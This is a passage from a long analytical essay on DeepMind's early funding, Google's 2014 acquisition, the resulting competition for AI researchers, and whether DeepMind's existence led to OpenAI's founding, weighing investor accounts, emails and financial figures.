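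The most detailed figures for the third round come from a summary of Mallaby's book. They may be unreliable, because the same summary converts Thiel's £1.4 million into $1.85 million, which is wrong for 2010. According to the summary, DeepMind hoped to raise $65 million and got just over $25 million. Horizons put in $13.6 million and Founders Fund $9.2 million, which leaves a little over $2 million from everyone else, including Tallinn. The summary also gives a total of more than $50 million for all three rounds. If so, the second round must have raised over $20 million, which is hard to reconcile with what Hassabis remembers.

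### The first cheque

Most investors turned DeepMind down. tremendous.blog's *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), by an investor who looks at a couple of thousand start-ups a year, lists the reasons: no product, no revenue, no path to revenue and an inexperienced founder. Calling Hassabis inexperienced is a little unfair, since he had run a games studio for seven years, though the way the studio ended cannot have helped. He recalls that finding the initial funding was "very hard".

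These reasons were sensible, which makes the refusals stronger evidence that the money would have been hard to find elsewhere. The investors were applying rules that work for nearly every other company, and another fifty investors with the same rules would probably have refused too. If the refusals had come from distraction or a bad mood, Hassabis could have just kept asking, but as it was he needed an investor who didn't apply the usual rules.

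The people who said yes, or nearly did, were all unusual. Two of them, Thiel and the eccentric financier David Gammon, were not mainly concerned with when DeepMind would have something to sell. Thiel had told the 2009 Singularity Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising, because he thought the world needed new technology to escape economic decline. Gammon was the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor before Thiel, according to a passage of Mallaby's book that Ferriss reads aloud. He saw "a deeply religious aspect to AGI" and thought of it as finding God's algorithm.

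Founders Fund also let individual partners back a company on their own conviction. Most venture capital firms vote on each deal, so a few doubtful partners can block it. Thiel thought that voting produced a portfolio of companies nobody objected to, when nearly all the profits in venture capital come from a few improbable successes. Nosek believed strongly in DeepMind, but the same partners might well have turned it down under an ordinary voting rule, so the first cheque depended on how Founders Fund made decisions as well as on Thiel.

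On the other hand, DeepMind did not need much money to start. In *The Future of AI* (2026), a public conversation with the computer scientist Wendy Hall, Hassabis says that he raised "a couple of million" and hired world-class researchers from all over Europe for about 50,000 a year each. At that salary, £2 million would pay twenty researchers for two years, not counting rent and computers, and half as much would pay ten. Thousands of people could have afforded that, so one willing backer would have been enough.

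Hassabis could probably have reached a few of those people with an introduction or two. Gammon was interested. Tallinn had made a fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009, and that March, in a four-hour conversation, Yudkowsky had convinced him that AI was a threat to humanity. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, was about to back Vicarious.

But most of these people were linked to one another, often through Thiel, who also had a stake in Vicarious. His name must have reassured those who invested in DeepMind after him. The answer therefore depends on which part of the history is changed. If Thiel had only said no in August 2010, Hassabis would still have been at a gathering of the people most sympathetic to his project, but that gathering might not have existed if Thiel had never taken an interest in AI.

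A smaller first round would also have put DeepMind at risk. With half the money, it might have closed before its program won its first point at Pong.

Hassabis would probably have raised a million or two elsewhere within about a year. He was exceptionally persistent, he needed only one other eccentric investor, and he could have started with less. But the price he accepted suggests that he had no other offer at the time, and Mallaby says there was "no plan B", so there is a real chance that nobody else would have funded him.

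### The later rounds

DeepMind's third round is a rare case in which an investor did drop out, so we can see what happened next. By late 2012 Thiel no longer wanted to put in more money because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and, more surprisingly, too mainstream. The other partners at Founders Fund wanted to know what the product would be. Hassabis found this exasperating because he thought AGI would transform every product. As Mallaby told it to Ferriss, Hassabis replied, "No, it's all of the widgets."

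Nosek kept assuring Hassabis that Founders Fund would lead the next round. A lead investor agrees on the price and usually invests the most, and other investors tend to wait for one. At the last minute, Founders Fund decided not to lead, and the round failed.

Suleyman then went to Chau. DeepMind had earlier offered her only $2.5 million of the round, which was less than she wanted. She now invested more than five times the original offer. So DeepMind replaced its lead investor quickly enough to survive, but it raised less than 40% of what it had hoped for. Even this result overstates how well DeepMind could have done without Founders Fund, which still contributed $9.2 million. Without that money or a replacement for it, DeepMind would have had about $16 million.

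Mallaby thinks this was nobody's fault. A venture capital fund usually lasts about ten years and needs its companies to be sold or go public within that time, while Legg expected AGI in about 2030. The better DeepMind's research went, the more money it needed and the more awkward this mismatch became. Suleyman used to tell people that DeepMind had the billionaires Thiel, Chau and Musk behind it. He later admitted that this was a bluff, because none of them had promised to pay for a decade of research. Their backing therefore doesn't show that money was plentiful.

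The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes Hassabis as saying, "I was barely able to scrape together $10 million rounds." The quote comes from *The Future of AI*, where he was defending the 2014 sale to Google and said that staying independent would have taken $7 billion, which was not available then. The remark is therefore about the years just before the sale, not about Thiel's cheque, which was much smaller than $10 million. It also fits badly with a third round of $25 million. Hassabis was speaking more than twelve years later and may have been rounding down, or the figures in the summary of Mallaby's book may be too high, but either way he could raise only a tiny fraction of what he thought he needed.

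According to the newsletter, Hassabis considers this a problem of timing, because giant funding rounds of the kind the Japanese company SoftBank made famous arrived about a year too late for him. That seems to excuse the investors too easily, since SoftBank's Vision Fund started in 2017, three years after the sale.

Funding of $10 million to $25 million looks replaceable by 2012. Chau was willing to invest more than DeepMind first asked of her, and Vicarious raised $15 million that August in a round led by Moskovitz's investment firm, not Thiel's. Raising hundreds of millions seems to have been much harder, since DeepMind tried to raise just $65 million and could not.

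This also helps reconcile two accounts of DeepMind's finances at the time of the sale. Hodson says the company had plenty of cash, while Mallaby describes it as short of money. The AI Corner puts researchers' salaries at roughly £100,000 by then, so fifty researchers would have cost £5 million a year, or about $8 million. If offices, computers and other staff doubled that to $16 million, a round of $25 million would have lasted about a year and a half. That is comfortable for a start-up but very short for a project that might take until 2030.

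If Chau had also said no, DeepMind would probably still have survived, because by 2013 it had a team that both Google and Facebook wanted. It would have sold itself sooner, for less money and from a weaker bargaining position. The later investors therefore affected how long the lab stayed independent much more than whether it existed. They also brought connections that other investors would not have brought. Musk, who later tried to buy DeepMind himself, boasted about his investment to Larry Page, which may be one reason Google became interested.

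### Tallinn's plan to displace careless money

Tallinn helped fund AI even though he thought it could destroy humanity. He explained why in 2023, in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*: "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care."

Suppose a company wants to raise a fixed amount, and more investors want to join than it has room for. If a cautious investor takes a share of the round, a careless one has to stay out. The company raises the same amount and moves no faster, but one of its owners now worries about safety and can say so to the people in charge.

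The displacement argument works only if the round is full. If there is room left, the cautious investor keeps nobody out, and the company just has more money. In general, if a fraction d of an investment displaces other money, the company gains the remaining 1 − d, so an investment with d = 1 does not speed the company up at all. Tallinn's critics say that he helped to start the race, which requires d to be close to 0, while his own justification holds only if d is close to 1. Nobody can consistently hold both that his money was indispensable to DeepMind and that it only replaced somebody else's.

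Whether other money could have replaced Tallinn's in the third round depends on the month. While DeepMind was still limiting Chau to $2.5 million, a dollar from Tallinn could well have displaced a dollar from her. After Founders Fund gave up the lead, the round was about $40 million short, and no careless investor was ready to fill the gap. Chau might still have added a little more without Tallinn, so d was probably somewhere in between.

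The sums were small in any case. If the figures are right, Tallinn put at most about $2 million into that round, which would have paid for six or seven weeks of research at an illustrative spending rate of $16 million a year. His contribution to the second round is unknown, but his final stake of 1% suggests that it was modest too.

Displacement makes even less sense as a reason to write the first cheque, when almost every investor has said no and there is nobody to displace. By his own principle, Tallinn would have been a poor substitute for Thiel in 2010, but he has not always followed it. He later led a $124 million round for Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had just started, even though he worried that founding another lab amounted to "proliferation". A founder as persuasive as Hassabis might have convinced him to invest in 2010 too.

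In 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that the strategy, which he called "Plan A," had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and he complained that people in the industry were worried in private but avoided acting on it in public. His complaint was about influence, so it doesn't settle whether his money had sped up the labs. He never had much influence at DeepMind because he owned only 1% of it, and his ownership ended when Google bought the company.

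### How long a delay?

Suppose that Thiel had refused in 2010. With invented numbers, say there was a 70% chance that Hassabis would have found another investor, which would have delayed the lab by 9 months, and a 30% chance that he would not. In that case, say it would have taken 36 months before he or somebody else managed to open a similar lab. The expected delay is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

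0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 36 = 6.3 + 10.8 = 17.1 months

None of these inputs comes from data, so the table keeps the 9 months fixed and shows how the answer changes as the other two vary.

| Chance of no substitute investor | 36-month delay if none | 60-month delay if none | 120-month delay if none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 30% | 17 months | 24 months | 42 months |
| 50% | 23 months | 35 months | 65 months |

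If the chance that Hassabis would have found no substitute investor was only 10%, the estimated delay is 12 to 20 months, even if the wait for another lab could have been as long as ten years. If he had an even chance of finding one, the estimate ranges from two years to more than five, depending on how soon another lab would have appeared. Thiel's importance therefore depends partly on how rare people like Hassabis were, because losing one company for lack of money would have mattered less if other founders were soon to start similar labs.

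The 17-month figure is also an average of two very different outcomes. In the more likely one, DeepMind opens nine months late, in August 2011, more than a year before AlexNet, and hires nearly the same people. In the other, a similar lab opens 36 months late, in November 2013, when Google already employs Geoffrey Hinton and Facebook is about to hire Yann LeCun. Hassabis says in *The Future of AI* that he had Europe's researchers largely to himself for six or seven years, so a lab that started three years late would have missed about half of that time. The 36-month delay would probably have done more than four times the damage of the nine-month one.

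## What Google's purchase did to corporate aims and researchers' pay

Google agreed to pay $44 million for a company of three people thirteen months before it bought DeepMind in January 2014. The earlier deal is a reason to doubt the common view that DeepMind's price started a bidding war for AI researchers and turned the big technology companies towards AGI. If both changes had already begun, the DeepMind purchase mattered less than people think, and a world without DeepMind would look more like the real one.

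### The auction of Hinton's company

The three people were Geoffrey Hinton and the two students who had built AlexNet with him, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. In the autumn of 2012 Baidu offered them $12 million to join. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI race, quotes Hinton as saying, "We did not know how much we were worth." He turned Baidu down, consulted lawyers and decided to hold an auction that December.

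Google, Microsoft and Baidu raised the bids to $20 million and then $25 million. Microsoft dropped out above $30 million, came back at $37 million and dropped out again. Baidu and Google kept bidding until $44 million, when Hinton and his students stopped the auction because they wanted to work for Google. The bids were still rising, so somebody would probably have paid more.

People in the industry call such a purchase an acquihire, because the buyer mainly wants the staff. Google paid nearly $15 million for each of the three staff, although two were students.

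DeepMind also bid, but gave up early. The final price was far more than the roughly $25 million DeepMind raised in its third funding round. Hassabis could no longer expect to find good researchers whom nobody else was trying to hire. He had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, the arrival of the big companies persuaded him that he had to sell. If so, the bidding war helped to cause DeepMind's sale, whereas the common story is that the sale caused the bidding war.

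### The contest for DeepMind in 2013

Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had probably known about DeepMind since 2012. Elon Musk met Hassabis at a conference that year and invested $5 million. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Isaacson (2023) says Musk described the company to Page a few weeks later. Page also saw a demonstration of the Atari program, so Google knew of the work before DeepMind published it.

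Accounts differ on when Google and Facebook began competing to buy DeepMind. Metz and colleagues, citing three unnamed people, write that both companies were trying to buy it by the end of 2012. Mallaby writes in the Wall Street Journal that Page approached Hassabis in June 2013. Both accounts may be right about Google, since a company can be interested for months before its chief executive makes an approach. The earlier date is harder to believe for Facebook, which had only just started a deep learning group in September 2013. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts* (2013) gives the group's size as eight people.

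Facebook seems to have offered more money, at least to the founders. But USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from the Swiss university where Legg took his doctorate, cites analysts who told the Financial Times that Google offered better terms. Both claims may be true if "terms" includes more than money. DeepMind's founders wanted a ban on military uses of their technology and an independent board to oversee any AGI they built. Google accepted both conditions and Facebook refused them, so a founder who cared about them could reasonably have preferred Google's offer even if it was for less money.

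Hassabis also had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. According to *Book Review*, he decided against Facebook because Zuckerberg did not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. This is the winner's account, and it makes Hassabis look principled, but it fits Facebook's agreement in March 2014, two months after losing DeepMind, to pay $2 billion for Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets.

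Facebook meanwhile pursued other researchers. On 9 December 2013 it announced a new AI centre with New York University under Yann LeCun (Lever, *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*, 2013). It also tried to hire LeCun's former colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu from DeepMind. If he had accepted, DeepMind would have lost one of its most valuable researchers while Google was working out what those researchers were worth.

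DeepMind had no customers or products, so Google had few ways to value it other than by its staff. Jeff Dean, an engineer who had helped start Google Brain, inspected its code. By Mallaby's account, Google then counted 30 or 40 scientists and valued them at about $10 million each, or $300 million to $400 million in total. DeepMind got Google to roughly double that, which fits the better-informed reports of a price between $600 million and $650 million.

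The price per person depends heavily on which staff are counted. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) reports Yoshua Bengio's estimate that DeepMind had about 50 staff, about a dozen of them experts in deep learning. The table uses the highest reported price, $650 million.

| Purchase | People counted | Price per person |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's company | 3 | $15 million |
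| DeepMind | about 50, all staff | $13 million |
| DeepMind | 30 to 40 scientists | $16 million to $22 million |
| DeepMind | about 12 deep learning experts | $54 million |

Counting all the scientists seems fairest, since Google was also getting reinforcement learning specialists, whom Bengio's count of a dozen may leave out. By that measure, Google paid only a little more per scientist than it had for Hinton and his students. The January 2014 purchase was new in the number of people Google acquired at once.

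Much of DeepMind's price went to investors, so its researchers did not receive these sums. Hinton and his students, by contrast, owned the company they sold. Hodson reports that DeepMind's early backers made a return of 5,000%, which would be about £70 million on Peter Thiel's first £1.4 million. Hassabis's shares were probably worth around £100 million. The founders and early employees also had to stay for some years to receive all their money. This is common in acquihires, where the buyer gets little if the staff leave.

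### Whether DeepMind had to sell

DeepMind's cash in 2013 doesn't show that it could have stayed independent, because its costs were about to rise even if it hired nobody. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said in January 2014 that a leading deep learning expert had cost about as much the previous year as a top quarterback prospect in American football. That meant a salary of at least a million dollars a year. The blogger pbokelly (2014) quotes Lee's remark from Businessweek in *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines*.

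Suppose, as before, that DeepMind was spending $16 million a year and paying its researchers about £100,000 each. Raising the pay of its dozen deep learning experts to $1 million each to keep them would increase its yearly costs by about $10 million, to $26 million. A $25 million funding round would then last less than a year instead of a year and a half. DeepMind might have kept some people for less because they liked the work and believed in the aim, but Hassabis could not count on that while LeCun was offering jobs to DeepMind's researchers.

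He also wanted computing power, and *Book Review* says he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough of it. It adds that he resented the time he spent raising money. Both would have been reasons to want a rich owner even if DeepMind had money in the bank.

Hassabis has some reason to remember the sale as forced, since he had promised his staff independence and later spent years trying to regain it. Hodson relied on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, and some may have known more about DeepMind's cash than about its plans. Still, the failed funding round and the market for researchers both support Mallaby's picture of a company under strain. DeepMind could probably have survived 2014 without a sale, but it could hardly have kept all its best people and also expanded.

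### Musk, Facebook or independence

Musk heard about Google's plan to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013 and tried to stop it. He and Luke Nosek, who had championed DeepMind at Thiel's firm, looked for money for a rival bid. During a party in Los Angeles, they called Hassabis on Skype from an upstairs closet and talked for an hour. Isaacson quotes Musk as telling him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry."

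Isaacson traces the bid to Musk's arguments with Page over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. He places the fiercest one at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley, though Mallaby puts that party in Tarrytown, New York. Metz and colleagues date what is plainly the same quarrel to July 2015, which would be too late to have prompted the bid. But Musk had been raising the subject with Page since 2012, so their earlier conversations could still have motivated him.

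The bid failed, probably for lack of money. Thiel had already declined to put more into DeepMind, and Musk had two expensive companies to run. Musk took the dangers of AGI seriously, and under him the lab would have kept AGI as its goal. It would also have had far fewer computers, and Musk might have wanted its researchers for Tesla's self-driving cars, as he later wanted OpenAI's. AlphaGo would probably have come later, if at all.

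Facebook could easily have paid for DeepMind's research, but it had more practical uses in mind. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told MIT Technology Review in 2013 that an obvious place to use deep learning was the news feed, where software had to cut about 1,500 possible posts to the 30 to 60 a user would most like to see. Facebook also planned to publish general research, so DeepMind could still have done good science there. Without the founders' conditions, however, Facebook could have merged the team into LeCun's lab at any time. It put only two researchers on Go in 2015, which suggests it would have spent little on games.

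Ten people familiar with Hassabis's time at Google told Reuters (2025) that DeepMind's founders tried to shield the lab from Google after the sale, and that Hassabis worked for several years to spin it off or at least make it largely independent. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) adds that Hassabis and Suleyman got LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the effort, and that lawyers and bankers worked on it for three years.

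DeepMind lost about $570 million in 2018, and at that rate Hoffman's billion dollars would have run out in 21 months. An independent DeepMind would have spent less because it could not have paid Google's wages, but it would also have lost people to companies that could. *Book Review* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent lab could raise enough money, though with difficulty. Both did so after Google had shown what such a lab might be worth, an example Hassabis did not have to show investors in 2013.

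Google was probably the best owner available for a lab that wanted to spend years working on games and proteins. DeepMind would have been smaller or had less freedom if it had sold to Facebook or Musk, or stayed independent.

### Whether the purchase started the bidding war

Companies were competing hard for deep learning researchers well before January 2014. Lee said that Microsoft had grown from four full-time deep learning experts to 70 in three years and would have hired more if it could have found them. Baidu had opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley. Braun (2014), a machine learning researcher writing at the time of the DeepMind deal, lists a new Amazon laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore among the earlier investments.

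The field's main academic conference had already changed too. The Conversation's *Facebook turns to machine learning* (2013) reports that Google, Amazon, Yahoo, Microsoft, Baidu and the Russian search company Yandex attended the December 2013 meeting at Lake Tahoe. Zuckerberg came in person, accompanied by uniformed guards. The guards annoyed Alex Rubinsteyn, a researcher, who complained that Zuckerberg had crossed a boundary between universities and Silicon Valley.

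The companies had a good commercial reason to compete for deep learning researchers. Elliot Turner, who ran a small company selling access to deep learning software, told MIT Technology Review in September 2013 that new techniques for images or speech used to improve results by a fraction of a percent, while deep learning was improving them by 30% or more. A later article in The Conversation traces the competition for academics to the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, so most of it would have happened without DeepMind.

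The purchase may still have made the competition worse. Bengio thought there were only about 50 deep learning experts in the world, many of them graduate students. If a dozen worked at DeepMind, Google hired about a quarter of them in one deal, and every other company had to bid for the rest. Braun also noted that nobody had paid close to this price for an AI company before. Other researchers could now hope to start a company without a product and sell it for hundreds of millions of dollars.

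Such a shortage takes years to ease. Bengio told MIT Technology Review that he planned to train 15 graduate students instead of four, partly because companies that feared running out of recruits had begun to give him grants. A doctorate usually takes four or five years, so most students who started in 2014 would not have finished until 2018 or later. Pay would have stayed high until then even if no company had wanted more researchers than it did in 2013.

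DeepMind's accounts give some idea of how much pay rose. At the time of the sale, it paid researchers roughly £100,000 a year. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* puts its 2019 spending on staff and related costs at £468 million, or nearly half a million pounds for each of its roughly 1,000 employees. That figure includes more than salaries, and pay varied widely, with some leading scientists earning over $1 million. Even so, the average cost of an employee seems to have risen more than fourfold in about six years.

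Google's ownership explains part of this rise, because an independent DeepMind could not have paid such sums. The purchase didn't necessarily raise pay elsewhere. DeepMind had to pay well because Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft wanted the same researchers, and they would have wanted them without the purchase. It probably made the most difference to specialists in reinforcement learning, whom companies had mostly ignored until Google paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a team of them. Pay reports from these years usually group these specialists with other deep learning researchers, so the effect is hard to measure.

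Universities lost staff both before and after Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hinton and LeCun had taken jobs in industry before the sale. After it, Andrew Ng went to Baidu and Nando de Freitas, an Oxford professor, went to DeepMind. Bengio stayed at Montreal, saying, "I just didn't think earning 10 times more will make me happier." The Economist's *Million-Dollar Babies* describes universities struggling to keep their stars in 2016 and reports that technology companies had spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals the year before. Because that spending came after both AlexNet and the DeepMind sale, it isn't evidence of which mattered more.

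More recent pay is even weaker evidence about 2014, because by 2025 ChatGPT had given every large company a new reason to hire. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was complaining about a competitor, but even a fraction of that sum would have been extraordinary in 2014. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several of Google's top researchers had gone to competing labs, and that Dean was leaving to form a start-up with three colleagues.

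Researchers' pay would probably have risen from 2012 even without DeepMind, though perhaps a little more slowly, so the founders deserve little credit or blame for the bidding war.

### What Google paid for after the sale

Page wanted AI long before he bought DeepMind, as his early talks and his hiring of Ray Kurzweil show, so nobody there had to persuade him to pursue it. His father, Carl, had studied neural networks in the 1960s. Hodson reports that Page said early in his career he had built Google solely to found an AI company. In his arguments with Musk, he treated machines that surpass people as the next stage of evolution.

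Although Page already hoped for AGI, Google had used deep learning mostly to improve its products until it bought DeepMind in January 2014. The purchase gave Google a separate, funded laboratory in another country, whose staff worked full time towards AGI.

That budget soon exceeded the purchase price. The table combines the staff costs with DeepMind's pre-tax losses from 2016 to 2018, taken from Mind Matters (2019), and revenue figures from BNN Bloomberg and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*.

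| Year | Revenue | Staff costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | – | £127 million loss |
| 2017 | £54 million | £200 million | £281 million loss |
| 2018 | £103 million | £398 million | £470 million loss |
| 2019 | £266 million | £468 million | $649 million loss |
| 2020 | £826 million | – | £44 million profit |

From 2016 to 2018, DeepMind lost about £880 million, more than twice the roughly £400 million Google paid for it. (BNN Bloomberg gives a loss of £302 million for 2017.) By the end of 2018, it also owed its owner £883 million. Hassabis could not have borrowed that much from an investor who expected a product.

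Nearly all of DeepMind's revenue in 2020 came from other companies in the Alphabet group, which paid it for research, so its owner largely decided whether it made a profit. The profit it made that year therefore does not show that it had found customers outside the group. The same is true of later years. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the company received £1,325 million from the rest of the group, spent £1,114 million on administration and made a profit of £174 million. It still relied on a written promise of support from Google. Its spending is therefore a better guide than its profits to how much Alphabet valued it.

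Google's heavy spending on DeepMind does not prove that it shared DeepMind's aim, because it had other reasons to keep paying. Its managers may have wanted to keep DeepMind's researchers away from Facebook and Apple, and AlphaGo was excellent publicity. DeepMind also said that its programs had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres, though some insiders told Hodson that DeepMind had exaggerated the savings. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's finance chief, was scrutinising other loss-making subsidiaries, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be next. It survived, perhaps because Page was protecting it.

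The terms of the sale are similarly ambiguous. Hodson describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that would give an Ethics Board, instead of Google, control of any AGI DeepMind built. Page may have agreed to this because he took AGI seriously and saw why it needed special rules. But a company that thought AGI was a fantasy could also agree, because it would expect never to have to give up control.

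Google's promises on safety do not seem to have changed the company much. Isaacson says the safety council Page agreed to create met only once, at SpaceX, and Metz and colleagues date the meeting to August 2015. The founders had also insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In April 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology, and Axios reports that multiple employees have publicly said they resigned over it. Google DeepMind builds Google's main AI models, so little of the original ban can remain.

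Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015, was also less interested in AGI than Page. *Book Review* describes tension between him and Hassabis around 2017, when Pichai was focused on the nearer term and Google's founders were no longer active enough to counter him. Hassabis spent those years trying to get out of Google, which suggests that the purchase had not given the whole company a new aim.

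Other companies didn't take up the aim of building AGI either. For some years, they responded to Google's purchase by hiring more people to work on speech, pictures and advertisements. Just after the sale, Bengio said industry wanted to apply deep learning to its own tasks, which were "on the way towards AI, but still far from it." In a 2015 profile of LeCun, MIT Technology Review still described deep learning as a contest among technology companies to improve consumer services. This supports David Manheim's view that large companies, left to themselves, would have treated AI as a business tool.

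Google as a whole changed course only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2023, the year of the merger with Google Brain, DeepMind's administration expenses rose from £1,010 million to £1,391 million, which DeepMind attributes to staff costs. The purchase had kept an AGI lab running inside Google for nine years, but competition from OpenAI probably did more to make the rest of the company care about it.

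## Whether DeepMind caused OpenAI and the race that followed

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit lab to build AGI for everyone's benefit. Its founders have said many times, in private emails and later under oath, that they wanted a rival to Google, whose most ambitious AI lab was DeepMind. If DeepMind provoked them into starting OpenAI, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman are partly responsible for ChatGPT and the race that followed. That would be a far larger effect than any they had on researchers' pay.

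By June 2015, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed on the outline of a lab. In the usual story of OpenAI's origin, Peter Thiel talked to Altman about DeepMind, Altman became excited about AGI, Musk fell out with Larry Page, and Musk then heard DeepMind's plans at a safety meeting in August 2015 and decided to compete. The safety meeting came too late to give Altman and Musk the idea, and the quarrel with Page may also have come too late.

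### How Altman came to propose a lab

Thiel was a friend of Altman, who ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), gives some weight to their conversations about DeepMind. This part of the story is the hardest to check because it depends on memories of private conversations. Altman told Musk in June 2015 that Thiel was "very involved" at Y Combinator, and Thiel became one of OpenAI's first donors. But Thiel's interest in AGI went well beyond DeepMind, so he could have passed it on to Altman even if DeepMind had never existed.

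In *AI*, a blog post from February 2014, Altman named artificial intelligence as the trend people were probably ignoring. He thought it would most likely fail, as new technologies usually do, but that AGI "might work" and would then be the biggest development in technology ever. He wrote this within weeks of Google's purchase of DeepMind, so the sale may have been on his mind, though he says a friend's question at lunch prompted the post.

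A year later, Altman was more frightened than excited. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reprints two posts in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how such a machine might escape human control. He also recalled that his adviser at Stanford's AI lab had become excited about the field again because of the same one-algorithm theory of intelligence that had inspired Andrew Ng.

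Altman mentions DeepMind only in a footnote, and not by name. He wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning had both done better than he expected. His examples were programs that write captions for photographs and a program that beat people at video games just by looking at the screen. The second was evidently DeepMind's Atari program. It clearly impressed him, but so did the captioning programs, which came mostly from other labs.

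At that point Altman wanted governments to regulate AI and said nothing about starting a lab. He had changed his mind by 25 May 2015, when he sent Musk an email that is now part of the court record. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduce it. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by some kind of non-profit, and thought he could recruit many of the fifty or so best people. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

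On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan for a lab that would start with seven to ten people and try to create the first general AI. Five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, who had backed Vicarious. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

### Musk's quarrel with Page and the meeting at SpaceX

Musk had worried about AI for longer than Altman had, partly because of Hassabis. Isaacson writes that when the two first met, in 2012, Musk explained that a colony on Mars could preserve humanity if disaster struck the Earth. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of disasters, and Musk sat in silence for almost a minute. This conversation is better evidence that DeepMind's founders helped to cause OpenAI than anything Thiel may have told Altman, because Hassabis was describing the danger to OpenAI's future main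 donor two years before Bostrom published his book.

Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk dated the conversation to 2015, but accounts differ. If it took place in July 2015, he had already accepted Altman's plan. If it took place in 2013, he first tried to buy DeepMind and helped to start a rival lab only about two years later.

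Musk's earlier testimony also complicates the story. In a September 2025 deposition, he said his friendship with Page ended when Ilya Sutskever left Google for OpenAI, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. So the two men were apparently still friends while Musk was planning a competitor. The insult probably confirmed a fear he already had, and the story would appeal to a jury.

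DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX in August 2015. Musk was there, as was Reid Hoffman, who soon became an OpenAI donor. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis was furious afterwards because he thought they had listened to DeepMind's plans to use them against him. Musk had already agreed to a rival lab in the June emails, which strengthens Hassabis's complaint but also makes the meeting a poor explanation for OpenAI's existence. At most, what Musk heard there made him more determined, and perhaps more worried about DeepMind's progress.

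### Which rival the founders had in mind

Because Google owned DeepMind, an OpenAI founder who wrote "Google" in 2015 might have meant DeepMind, Google Brain or the whole company. The difference matters because Google would still have had Google Brain if DeepMind had never existed. The table lists the rivals that OpenAI's founders named in writing around the launch. The October email and Musk's suggestion for a name are from Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

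| Date | Subject | Rival named |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman proposes a lab | Google |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman's plan for the lab | None |
| October 2015 | Possible donors | Facebook |
| November 2015 | Musk suggests a name | DeepMind |
| 22 November 2015 | How much funding to announce | Google and Facebook |
| 11 December 2015 | Counteroffers to recruits | DeepMind |
| 11 December 2015 | Public announcement | None |
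| 22 February 2016 | Musk on researchers' pay | DeepMind |

Musk wrote most of the messages that single out DeepMind. He wanted to call OpenAI "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The phrase refers to the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over everyone. Musk's description was hostile, but it had some basis. Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought AGI would be safest if the best researchers built it together in a single project, and a second lab ended that hope.

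When OpenAI's founders discussed money, they usually saw their rivals as large companies in general rather than DeepMind in particular. Musk thought that announcing $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. In October, Altman had doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would contribute, because Facebook had its own AI lab.

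These emails are better evidence than anything the founders said later, because the founders wrote them before they had reputations to protect or a lawsuit to fight. But Altman's email of 25 May was also a pitch to Musk, who had tried to keep Google from buying DeepMind, so Google was the obvious threat to mention. In his public blog posts from earlier that year, Altman complained about careless AI development but did not name Google. The emails also became public through the lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, so each side had a reason to pick those that helped its case.

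OpenAI (2015) named no competitor in its launch announcement, but its founders may still have had some in mind. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Musk that the lab should enter the field as a "neutral group" to attract researchers, many of whom worked for its rivals.

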